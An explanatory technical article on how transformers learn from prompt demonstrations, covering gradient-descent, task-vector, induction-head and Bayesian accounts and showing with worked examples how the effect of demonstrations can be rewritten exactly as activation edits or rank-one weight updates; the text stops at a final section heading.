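# How transformers learn from examples in the prompt: the proposed mechanisms, and the view that examples act as an edit to activations

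## What in-context learning is and what has to be explained

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's performance on a task that comes from material in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model. After training they stay fixed, and the model applies the same ones to every prompt. The material that helps is usually a set of demonstrations, each an input together with the right output. After them comes the query, the new input that the model must answer. A language task might look like this:

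> hot → cold, tall → short, fast →

A capable model continues with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Given "fast →" alone, it would have no way to tell whether the user wanted an opposite, a French translation or the comparative "faster". (Answering a query with no demonstrations in the prompt goes by the name zero-shot.) The same thing happens with numbers:

> 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →

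These pairs come from the rule y = 2x, so the answer is 6.

The two prompts require different things of a model. English text often uses "fast" and "slow" as opposites, so the antonym demonstrations may only need to identify a relation already stored in the weights. Doubling is also familiar, but the number pairs could just as easily have come from a line with slope 2.7 or −0.31, and the model would then have to infer the slope from them.

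In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on over two dozen datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models often benefited more from demonstrations. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. The antonym prompt looks more like recognition and the numerical prompt more like learning, so a theory that explains one may well fail to explain the other.

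Some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use it to mean that models predict words late in a text better than words near its start. They measure it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th position and the 50th. A model can do well on that measure because a long document repeats names and phrases, so applying evidence about this broad sense to demonstrations, the main concern here, requires a further argument.

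### How demonstrations reach the answer

Large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what the layers do next as a series of additions. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the prompt while the network's weights stay fixed.

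A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the residual stream of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, one of several that run side by side. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Only attention heads move information from one token to another.

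A head does this in a few steps. It multiplies each token's residual stream by three weight matrices to get a key, an attention query and a value. (The attention query is a vector inside the head and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's attention query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. A function named softmax turns these scores into positive numbers $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and maps the mixture back into the residual stream with a further matrix $W_O$:

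$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

In the antonym prompt, the model's answer is computed from the residual stream at the final arrow. If an attention head's query at this arrow matches the keys at "cold" and "short", the head adds information from those two positions to the arrow's residual stream. Todd and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in the heads that mattered most for such tasks, which attended mainly to the demonstrations' outputs at the final token. The feed-forward networks at the arrow can transform whatever information arrives there, but they have no access to the demonstrations. The demonstrations can therefore influence the answer only through attention, apart from the minor effect of moving the query word to a later position in the text.

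A run on the whole antonym prompt and a run on "fast →" alone use the same weights and the same query tokens. Only the activations at those tokens differ, so that difference must account for the change from a guess to "slow". To explain this change, we have to identify what the heads bring over from the demonstrations and how the later layers turn it into the right answer for this query.

### Four accounts of the mechanism

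Engineers normally train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the error on some examples, then shift the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the forward pass, a single run from prompt to prediction, computes the result of taking such steps on the demonstrations, without changing the stored weights. In the numerical prompt, if the slope starts at 0, one gradient step on half the mean squared error of the two pairs, with a step size of 0.4, moves it to 2.

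The task-vector account comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. On their view the earlier layers compress the demonstrations into one vector, and the later layers use that vector to process the query without going back to the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues arrived at a similar picture by adding up the average outputs of a small set of attention heads. They named the sum a function vector and described it as a trigger for a procedure that the model can already carry out. (Other researchers use "task vector" for a difference between two sets of weights, which is a separate idea.)

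Olsson and colleagues attribute in-context learning mainly to pattern matching by induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it, so after A B … A, B becomes more likely. This rule gives the wrong answer if applied literally to the antonym prompt, because the current token is an arrow and the earlier arrows preceded "cold" and "short". The account therefore relies on a looser version, in which heads match and complete patterns that are similar but not identical.

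The Bayesian account treats demonstrations as evidence about which task the model faces. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a document tends to keep to one hidden theme, or concept, which a good predictor of text has to infer. They suppose that the model does the same with a prompt, and write its prediction as

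$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The model averages the answers that the candidate tasks would give, weighting each by how probable its task is given the prompt. The example "hot → cold" makes translation into French very unlikely, so that task's answer gets little weight. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extend this to direct changes in activations. They propose that these changes shift the model's prior belief in a concept, which is its belief before it sees any evidence.

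The four accounts can overlap. A model might infer the task in a roughly Bayesian way and store the result in a vector, using induction-like heads to move it there. von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent in the forward pass, and they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *When Context Sticks* (2026), a study of interference between examples in a prompt, presents the Bayesian and function-vector accounts as complements to the others. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for the simple mathematical functions on which transformers reportedly succeed.

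### Activation edits

If the demonstrations act by changing activations at the query, an experimenter can try to make the same change by hand. An activation edit is any change that someone makes directly to activations during a forward pass. The simplest is the additive edit,

$$h' = h + v,$$

which adds the same vector $v$ whatever the query is. Researchers often call $v$ a steering vector, and they commonly build it by subtracting the average activation over one group of prompts from the average over another. The same $v$ need not have the same effect everywhere. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect on the output depends on the activation already there and on what the remaining layers do with the sum.

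An affine edit multiplies the activation before adding to it:

$$h' = Mh + b,$$

with $M$ a number or a matrix. The method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) is a practical example. It adds a fixed direction $d$, but with a strength $c^\top h + c_0$ that depends on the current activation, and multiplying out gives

$$h' = (I + d\,c^\top)\,h + c_0\, d,$$

which has the affine form. Overwriting an activation with a stored one, as Hendel and colleagues do with their task vectors, also fits the formula, with $M$ equal to zero.

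The distinction could matter in both running examples. On the number line, adding 3 doubles 3 but takes 5 to 8, so doubling every number requires multiplication. For antonyms, if adding $v$ to the vector for "hot" gave "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would have to be zero, which is impossible if the two words have different vectors. Neither argument rules out an additive edit inside a transformer, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and the same added vector can have a different effect on each query. Todd and colleagues got antonyms for new words by adding a fixed vector, and they think the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers.

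### Same output, same algorithm, same parts

Suppose that editing a model's activations on the prompt "fast →" makes it answer "slow", and that the same edit works for many other words. The implications for in-context learning depend on which of three claims is being considered, and papers on the subject often conflate them. The first is that two computations give the same output. The second is that the model follows a particular algorithm, or sequence of steps. The third is that specific components, such as two attention heads in the middle layers, carry out the computation.

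Cognitive science has had the same problem in explaining minds. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) recounts Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from input to output, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm on the same basic operations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to language models: the problem a system solves, its algorithm and representations, and their physical realisation. It discusses Bayesian models at the level of the problem and induction heads at the level of realisation. The Bayesian and induction-head accounts may therefore be compatible.

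A correct answer to the numerical prompt is not enough to identify the method that produced it. A single gradient step with the step size above finds a slope of 2 and predicts 6. So does ordinary least squares, which computes the best-fitting slope directly as $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 10/5 = 2$. A different prompt can distinguish the two methods. If the second pair becomes 3 → 6, least squares still gives a slope of 2, while a gradient step with the same step size overshoots to 4.

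Tests of this kind have already cast doubt on some claims about algorithms. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites work in which transformers trained to do least-squares regression in context failed when the prompts came from a different distribution. A network that computed least squares would not fail in this way, so the result is evidence against that algorithm, but it doesn't identify the one in use. The general obstacle, according to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), is that training constrains which outputs a network produces for given inputs, but generally not how it computes them.

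Testing whether a component is responsible for in-context learning requires an intervention, such as disabling an attention head and seeing whether the ability disappears. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence for induction heads as strong and causal in small attention-only transformers, but mainly correlational in large models. Even if disabling a head removes the ability, we may still not know what the head computes.

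An activation edit can accurately reproduce the effect of demonstrations on a model's outputs, and be useful in practice, while the algorithm and components behind that effect remain unknown. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives an example from two models, each tested on one task. Function vectors changed the models' answers, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations that correct and scrambled demonstrations produced at the same layer. Copying in the activation that the correct demonstrations produced at that layer had almost no effect. The edit therefore led to similar answers without recreating the state that the demonstrations produce at that point in the network.

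Shih and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an edit counts as writing a task or a state into the model only if later operations use the new value as that state would require. They found one edit that meets this standard, in models they had fine-tuned to write out intermediate states while following a series of moves. When they changed the stored state, the models mostly applied the next move to the changed version. A comparable test for the numerical prompt would replace a slope of 2 with a slope of 3 inside the network, then check that the model answers 9 when the query is 3 and 15 when it is 5.

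## Algebra that holds for any transformer: demonstrations rewritten as an edit

For any single query, demonstrations affect a transformer exactly as an edit to its activations would. This follows from the way softmax attention averages its inputs, so no experiment is needed to show it. The same effect can also be rewritten algebraically as a change to the weights. Both results hold for every prompt and every setting of the weights, including settings with which a model learns nothing from the demonstrations, so they are not strong evidence about in-context learning.

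### Splitting the output of one attention head

Take one attention head at the last arrow of the antonym prompt. It has a score $s_j$ for every token so far, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention by computing $e^{s_j}$ for each token and dividing by the total. Call $e^{s_j}$ the unnormalised attention. Let $Z_D$ be its sum over the demonstration tokens and $Z_Q$ its sum over the query tokens, which here are "fast" and the arrow itself. Before the final matrix $W_O$, the head's output is

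$$u = \frac{1}{Z_D + Z_Q}\Big(\sum_{j \in Q} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j} v_j\Big).$$

Now mask the demonstrations, so that the head averages over the query tokens alone with the same scores. Its output becomes $u' = \frac{1}{Z_Q}\sum_{j \in Q} e^{s_j} v_j$. Substituting this into the first sum gives

$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad w = \frac{Z_Q}{Z_D + Z_Q}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{Z_D + Z_Q}\sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j} v_j .$$

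*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity in this form. The number $w$ is the share of attention left on tokens outside the demonstrations, and the vector $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. Together they make an affine edit of $u'$.

Suppose the unnormalised attention is 3 on "cold", 1 on "short", 4 on the two query tokens together, and negligible elsewhere. The total is 8, so $w = 4/8 = 0.5$. Let the value vectors be (4, 0) at "cold" and (0, 8) at "short" (real ones are much longer). Then $b = \tfrac{3}{8}(4, 0) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0, 8) = (1.5, 1)$. If the masked head outputs $u' = (2, 2)$, the full output is $0.5\,(2, 2) + (1.5, 1) = (2.5, 2)$.

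Pure addition can express the same change:

$$u = u' + \big[\,b - (1 - w)\,u'\,\big].$$

For "fast", the bracket equals (0.5, 0). But the bracket contains $u'$, so the vector to add depends on the query. The table shows two more queries after the same demonstrations, again with invented numbers.

| Query | Attention on "cold", "short", query tokens | $w$ | $b$ | $u'$ | $u$ | Vector to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
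| fast → | 3, 1, 4 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | (2, 2) | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 0) |
| tiny → | 3, 1, 4 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | (−2, 4) | (0.5, 3) | (2.5, −1) |
| early → | 1, 3, 12 | 0.75 | (0.25, 1.5) | (2, 2) | (1.75, 3) | (−0.25, 1) |

The attention pattern, $w$ and $b$ are the same for "fast" and "tiny", but the vector to add is quite different. With "early" the pattern changes, and $w$ and $b$ change with it. The demonstrations' keys and values are the same for every query, because the demonstrations come first in the text and tokens attend only to what precedes them. Queries differ in how strongly their tokens attend to the demonstrations.

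The identity is older than its use for demonstrations. It appears in work on prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training extra keys and values placed before every prompt while the weights stay frozen. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes attention with such a prefix as $(1 - \lambda)$ times the original attention plus $\lambda$ times attention to the prefix alone, and *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024) gives the same formula. In this section's notation, $\lambda$ is $1 - w$ and $b$ is $(1 - w)\,d$, where $d$ is the attention-weighted average of the demonstrations' values. In the "fast" example, $d$ is (3, 2), and the output (2.5, 2) lies halfway between $d$ and $u'$.

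In a prompt with ten times as many demonstration tokens at the same scores, $Z_D$ would be 40 and $w$ would fall to 4/44, or about 0.09. The head's output would then be close to $d$ almost regardless of $u'$. Xiong and colleagues point out that $w$ approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. In that limit, the affine edit becomes an overwrite, like the one Hendel and colleagues perform with task vectors.

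The masked output $u'$ comes from the run that contains the demonstrations, which matters for any attempt to reuse the edit. In the first layer, $u'$ matches what the head would produce on "fast →" alone, if the query tokens keep their positions in the text. By the second layer, the activations at "fast" and at the arrow contain information that first-layer heads moved there from the demonstrations, so masking the second-layer heads doesn't give the zero-shot output. Recreating the whole effect of the prompt therefore requires editing every head, in every layer, at every query token. If all those edits are exact, each layer receives the same input as in the original run, and the final answer is identical.

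### The same effect as a change of weights

In Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, the edit moves from the activations into the feed-forward network that follows attention. Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output for the last token $x$ of the query without the demonstrations, and $A(C, x)$ its output with them, where $C$ stands for the context. The difference is $\delta A = A(C, x) - A(x)$. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. The theorem is that removing the context and replacing $W$ with $W + \Delta W$ leaves the network's output unchanged, if

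$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}.$$

The proof starts by multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$. Since $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$, the fraction cancels and leaves $W\,\delta A$. The new matrix therefore turns $A(x)$ into $W A(x) + W\,\delta A = W A(C, x)$, which is what the old matrix computed with the demonstrations present. The rest of the feed-forward network then receives the same input and gives the same result. The only condition is that $A(x)$ isn't zero.

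The numbers for "fast" can serve again, if the head's output goes straight into the feed-forward network. Then $A(x) = (2, 2)$ and $\delta A = (0.5, 0)$. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\frac{(2 \;\; 2)}{8} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the changed matrix maps (2, 2) to (5, 2). The original matrix maps the output with demonstrations, (2.5, 2), to (5, 2) as well.

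$\Delta W$ is an implicit weight update. Adding it to $W$ would have the same effect as the context, but the model never changes its weights. It is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Dherin and colleagues also prove that it is the smallest update with this effect, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It does not change the output of $W$ for any input at right angles to $A(x)$.

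Many larger updates would work equally well, because the update only has to give the right result for a single vector, $A(x)$. Adding any matrix that sends $A(x)$ to zero gives another valid update. The mathematicians choose the smallest one because it is simple, and nothing in the network's operation favors it over the others.

Real transformer blocks also have skip connections, so attention output goes both into the feed-forward network and directly into the residual stream. Changing $W$ can't correct the second path. Dherin and colleagues therefore add $\delta A$ to the bias at the end of the block, and they describe this as functionally the same as adding a task vector to the activations. Adding $\delta A$ to the attention output before the paths divide would be simpler and would correct both, since the sum is $A(C, x)$ by definition. The weight formula is thus another way to write an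 additive edit that was already exact.

For a deep network, they repeat the calculation layer by layer. Once the first block's output matches, the second block receives the right input and has its own update, and so on. They checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs of the intermediate blocks agreed to about $10^{-6}$ between the run with the context and the run with changed weights, a gap small enough to be rounding error. The test could have failed only if the derivation or the code contained a mistake, so the result confirms both.

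Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the paper's original treatment of skip connections didn't match standard transformers, because the feed-forward network received the attention output without the token's own residual stream. They corrected this, added the normalisation steps that usual models have, and extended the theorem to every token in the prompt. Their general formula is

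$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(g - f)\,f^{\top}}{\lVert f \rVert^2},$$

with $f$ the feed-forward input for the query run alone and $g$ the input at any chosen token of the full prompt. A bias change again handles the skip connection.

Their extension also shows that the theorem's formula works for any nonzero $f$ and any $g$, even if both are drawn at random. For example, $g$ can belong to a different word. Given only the final arrow of the antonym prompt, a suitable weight change makes the block produce what it originally produced at "hot".

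Both identities also hold for any weights and any prompt. If a transformer with random weights is given "purple → 17, the → of, fast →", it will output gibberish, but some $w$ and $b$ for each head, and some $\Delta W$ for each layer, will still reproduce that output exactly. Neither identity can therefore explain why a trained model answers "slow".

### How the update becomes gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues go on to connect the weight update with learning. They feed in the context one token at a time and compute the implicit update after each, which gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ Each step, they show, has the form of gradient descent:

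$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W), \qquad h = \frac{1}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}.$$

The definition of the matrix $\Delta_i$ uses the change that token $i+1$ makes to the attention output. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$, so the loss $L_i$ is linear in $W$ and its gradient is $\Delta_i$ at every $W$.

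Any sequence of numbers can be written as a series of gradient steps. Suppose a single weight goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-2W$ and the second is a gradient step on $3W$. Both losses were chosen after the fact to produce these moves. The implicit updates get their gradient form in the same way, since each step is $-h\Delta_i$ and the loss $L_i$ is built from $\Delta_i$.

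Unlike the error that ordinary training reduces, $L_i$ contains no right answers, and it has no minimum because it is linear. Von Oswald and colleagues make a much more specific claim, that the forward pass takes gradient steps on the prediction error of the demonstrations. A model could satisfy every equation above without doing anything close to this.

In the same paper, Dherin and colleagues go beyond the algebra with an experiment. They took a one-layer transformer already trained on linear regression and computed the implicit update from the first $i$ examples in a prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the same weight matrix on those examples by gradient descent, one example at a time, with a step size tuned for the task. Error on a test query fell similarly in both cases, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

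The error would fall with any two methods that learn the line, so the agreement in direction is more interesting. The theorem also holds for a random network, but there would be no reason to expect that network's implicit updates to resemble fine-tuning. The result comes from a single layer trained only on this kind of problem, with two-dimensional inputs, so we can't assume it carries over to a language model given the antonym prompt.

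Dherin and colleagues also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary. The theorem applies to both, since it requires only a layer that can run with or without context. With attention, successive examples changed the implicit update less and less, while with the recurrent layer the changes stayed erratic. The researchers offer this difference as a reason why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

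If so, the explanation lies in the particular updates each network produces, because the identity holds for good and poor learners alike. The steady shrinking is also partly a result of averaging. When attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, one more token can shift the average by only about $1/n$ of the distance between that token and the average, whatever the token contains, so irrelevant examples would also have a diminishing effect.

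### Modern language models

The original theorem uses a bias vector at the end of each block to absorb the skip connection, but many current models have no such vector. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues put the correction elsewhere. For the Llama and Falcon families, they make a second rank-one change, to the last matrix of the feed-forward network. Google's Gemma models normalise the feed-forward output and then multiply it, entry by entry, by a trained scale vector, so the correction goes into that vector.

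Goldwaser and colleagues reduce the requirement to two properties. The first part of the block must have parameters that can compensate for any change in its input, and the last part must have parameters that can add any desired vector to its output. Most common designs have both properties, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. A block that ended in a normalisation step with a fixed scale would fail the requirement, because its output could never exceed a certain length and so couldn't absorb a large enough change in attention. They say that no real architecture has this feature.

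The procedure first runs the model on the full prompt and records the activations after every layer. It then runs the model without the prompt and, working up from the first layer, computes the weight change that makes each layer reproduce its recorded activations. One test gave Gemma 3 1B a prompt for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast by a slightly annoyed robot. For each new word, the program recomputed all the weight changes so that they covered the prompt and everything generated so far.

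With 32-bit arithmetic, the changed model chose the same token as the original at every step. With 16-bit arithmetic, agreement dropped to 87.5% because the Gemma correction divides by numbers that may be close to zero. A more stable version of the update brought agreement back to 100%. On Falcon-7B, the match was perfect even with 16-bit arithmetic. When the two models chose different tokens, the researchers made the changed model continue from the original's token so that errors could not build up.

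The five text prompts shown were instructions, such as writing a haiku about three siblings or explaining a computer bug to a medieval peasant, and none contained demonstrations. One asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life with no letter "e", and the original model did not follow the restriction. The changed model closely matched the original on that prompt too. An exact equivalence must reproduce a model's failures as well as its successes, so a close match doesn't show whether the model has learned from its context.

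These results do not show where in-context learning happens, because the effect of the demonstrations can be written as an edit to different weights. Dherin and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network is a natural place to store adaptation to the context. Xiong and colleagues put the effect of the same demonstrations into the attention layer's output matrix, also exactly, by scaling each head's columns by $w$ and adding the contribution of $b$ as a bias. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would work, and that in theory the last layer alone could absorb the entire context, although numerical errors interfere.

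In GPT-J, the attention layer and feed-forward network run in parallel on the same input, so within a block the feed-forward network receives nothing that attention has just retrieved from the demonstrations. An exact update to the feed-forward weights still exists, but it has to supply the attention layer's entire contribution. The update's location therefore reflects the researchers' choice.

Goldwaser and colleagues list as a limitation that being able to compress context into weights doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. Their procedure is another reason for caution, because it has to run the full prompt before it can compute the update. It therefore starts from the activations that in-context learning produced and doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

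### An edit for one query and an edit for the task

Researchers hope to use activation edits to extract the effect of demonstrations once and reuse it for every new query. The exact updates can't be reused this way. For example, the $\Delta W$ computed for "fast" turns the input for "tiny", (−2, 4), into (−3.5, 4), when the correct result is (1, 3).

Sometimes a different edit works for several queries. "Fast" and "tiny" share the same $w$ and $b$, so the affine edit $u = 0.5\,u' + (1.5, 1)$ is correct for both. As a change of weights, this edit replaces $W$ with $wW$ and adds the constant vector $Wb$. That change is generally not of rank one, so the simplest update for a single query is a poor guide to a reusable one.

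This edit also fails for "early", which has the same $u'$ as "fast", (2, 2), but requires a different output. Any rule that uses only $u'$ gives both queries the same output, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Such a rule lacks information about how much attention each query gives to "cold" and "short", which depends on the query's tokens in a way that $u'$ doesn't record.

One exact and reusable edit is to keep the keys and values of all the demonstration tokens and compute $w$ and $b$ afresh for every query. Engineers do this routinely to save time when many requests share the same opening text. However, it stores the demonstrations in another form, and later tokens still have to attend to them. A much smaller edit would be more useful, but it will usually be approximate.

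For an additive edit, the size of the error is easy to work out when $w$ and $b$ are constant. The best single vector, in the sense of least squared error, is the average of the exact vectors. For query $i$ it misses by

$$(1 - w)\,(u'_i - \bar{u}'),$$

where $\bar{u}'$ is the average of $u'$ over the queries. A fixed vector therefore works well at heads that pay little attention to the demonstrations, and at heads whose masked output hardly varies from query to query. For "fast" and "tiny" the average is (1.5, −0.5), which is off by (1, −0.5) in one case and by the opposite amount in the other. Whether such an error spoils the final answer depends on the layers that follow.

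An affine edit with averaged parameters avoids that source of error and leaves only the error from variation in $w$ and $b$. Xiong and colleagues measured this variation in two Qwen3 and two Llama models, on translation, reversing a sequence of letters and school mathematics problems. They kept eight demonstrations fixed and changed the query 32 times. On average across models and tasks, the standard deviation of $w$ was less than a tenth of its mean at 80.7% of sites (a site is one head at one token position). At 92.1% of sites, the average cosine similarity between the $b$ vectors for different queries was above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

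When they replaced the eight demonstrations with eight others, the new values of $w$ across sites still correlated at 0.96 or higher with the old ones, and the average cosine similarity between the old and new $b$ ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. So the edit seems to depend more on the task than on the particular examples.

These figures probably make the edit look more reusable than it is. A head that ignores the demonstrations has a $w$ near 1 for every query, so it counts as stable although it contributes nothing. Cosine similarity also does not measure differences in length. And the percentages give every site equal weight, although a few sites may determine the answer. On a task of deleting repeated letters, averaging over 24 queries instead of 8 left the share of sites with a stable $w$ almost unchanged, at about 89%, but raised replay accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.5% to 28.9%. Xiong and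 colleagues infer that the extra queries mainly improved the estimates at a few critical sites.

Reusable weight changes have the same difficulty. Dherin and colleagues state that, for transformer blocks in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly, and they propose fitting one by least squares over a set of sample queries. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for Gemma 3 1B. The fixed update matched the full prompt on adding and multiplying short lists of numbers, but reached only 47.6% on naming capital cities, compared with 79.0% for the prompt.

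Much of the trouble comes from the softmax. Its denominator, $Z_D + Z_Q$, mixes the demonstrations with the query, and its exponentials make each share of attention a nonlinear function of the query. Linear attention drops the softmax and weights each value directly by the dot product of its key with the attention query $q$. The demonstrations then contribute

$$\sum_{j \in D} v_j\,(k_j^{\top} q) = \Big(\sum_{j \in D} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q .$$

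The matrix in brackets depends only on the demonstrations, so for this simplified kind of attention the same edit is exact for every query. If the keys are the demonstrations' inputs and the values are their outputs, the matrix is proportional to the first gradient step that a linear model, starting from zero weights, would take on the squared error of those examples.

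## Weights that make attention perform gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights by hand for a single linear attention layer so that its prediction matches the result of one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. This equivalence requires particular weights, unlike the identities that hold for any transformer, so a real network may or may not have them.

### The construction

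Each token holds a whole demonstration, with the input stacked on the output as $(x_i, y_i)$. The model to fit is linear, $y = Wx$, with starting weights $W_0$ and the loss

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

The attention layer that matches this step has the matrices

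$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where $P$ does the job of the output matrix $W_O$. The first two matrices keep a token's input and discard its output, so the score between demonstration $i$ and a token with input $x$ is simply $x_i^{\top}x$. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on that demonstration. With no softmax, the layer multiplies each error by its score, adds up the results, scales them by $\eta/N$ and adds them to the token's $y$-entry:

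$$y \;\leftarrow\; y + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x \;=\; y - \Delta W\,x .$$

The minus sign is a convention that lets the layer apply the same update rule to every token. At a demonstration, the layer subtracts the part of the target that the gradient step accounts for, leaving a smaller target for the next layer. The query token has no known answer, so it starts at $-W_0x$ and ends at $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Multiplying this by −1 gives the new prediction.

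The numerical prompt has demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. With a starting weight of 0, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input, 1 or 2, and adding the products gives −10. If $\eta$ is 0.2, then $\eta/N$ is 0.1, and gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × −10 from the weight. The weight moves from 0 to 1.0, and the prediction for 3 is 3.0.

The attention layer gets there without computing a weight. The scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, the values are −2 and −4, and the weighted sum is −30. Multiplied by 0.1, that makes the query's $y$-entry −3.0. With the sign flipped, the prediction is

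$$0.1\,(2\cdot 1\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 2\cdot 3) = 3.0 .$$

The right answer is 6, and a step of this size covers half the distance. More layers with the same weights take more steps:

| Layers | Demonstration tokens | Query token | Prediction | Weight in ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
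| 3 | (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The network's layers change the data, whereas ordinary training would change the weight, so the numbers in the last column appear nowhere in the network. For a linear model, the two procedures give the same predictions.

### What the construction leaves out

Several features of language models don't match this construction. The construction keeps the query token out of the keys and values. Excluding it makes no difference in the first layer, because its $y$-entry is 0. In the second layer, the prediction would fall to 1.8 if the query token also attended to its own entry of −3.

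The demonstrations must also attend to each other in both directions, but tokens in a language model attend only to earlier tokens. If the demonstrations are restricted in the same way, the first layer shrinks the target at (1, 2) to 1.8 instead of 1, and the second prediction becomes 4.74. The first prediction doesn't change because the query comes last.

The factor $\eta/N$ is part of the weights, so it is correct for only one number of demonstrations. If the prompt contained the same two pairs three times, the layer above would output 9.

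Text also puts inputs and outputs in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can merge them by using position to copy each output into its input's token. (In a model that can't look ahead, the layer would have to copy the input into the output's token instead.) They also handle nonlinear tasks. If a feed-forward network first turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention layer performs a gradient step for the model $y = W m(x)$. With $m(x) = x^2$, for example, this model could learn a parabola.

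### Why the edit is a matrix

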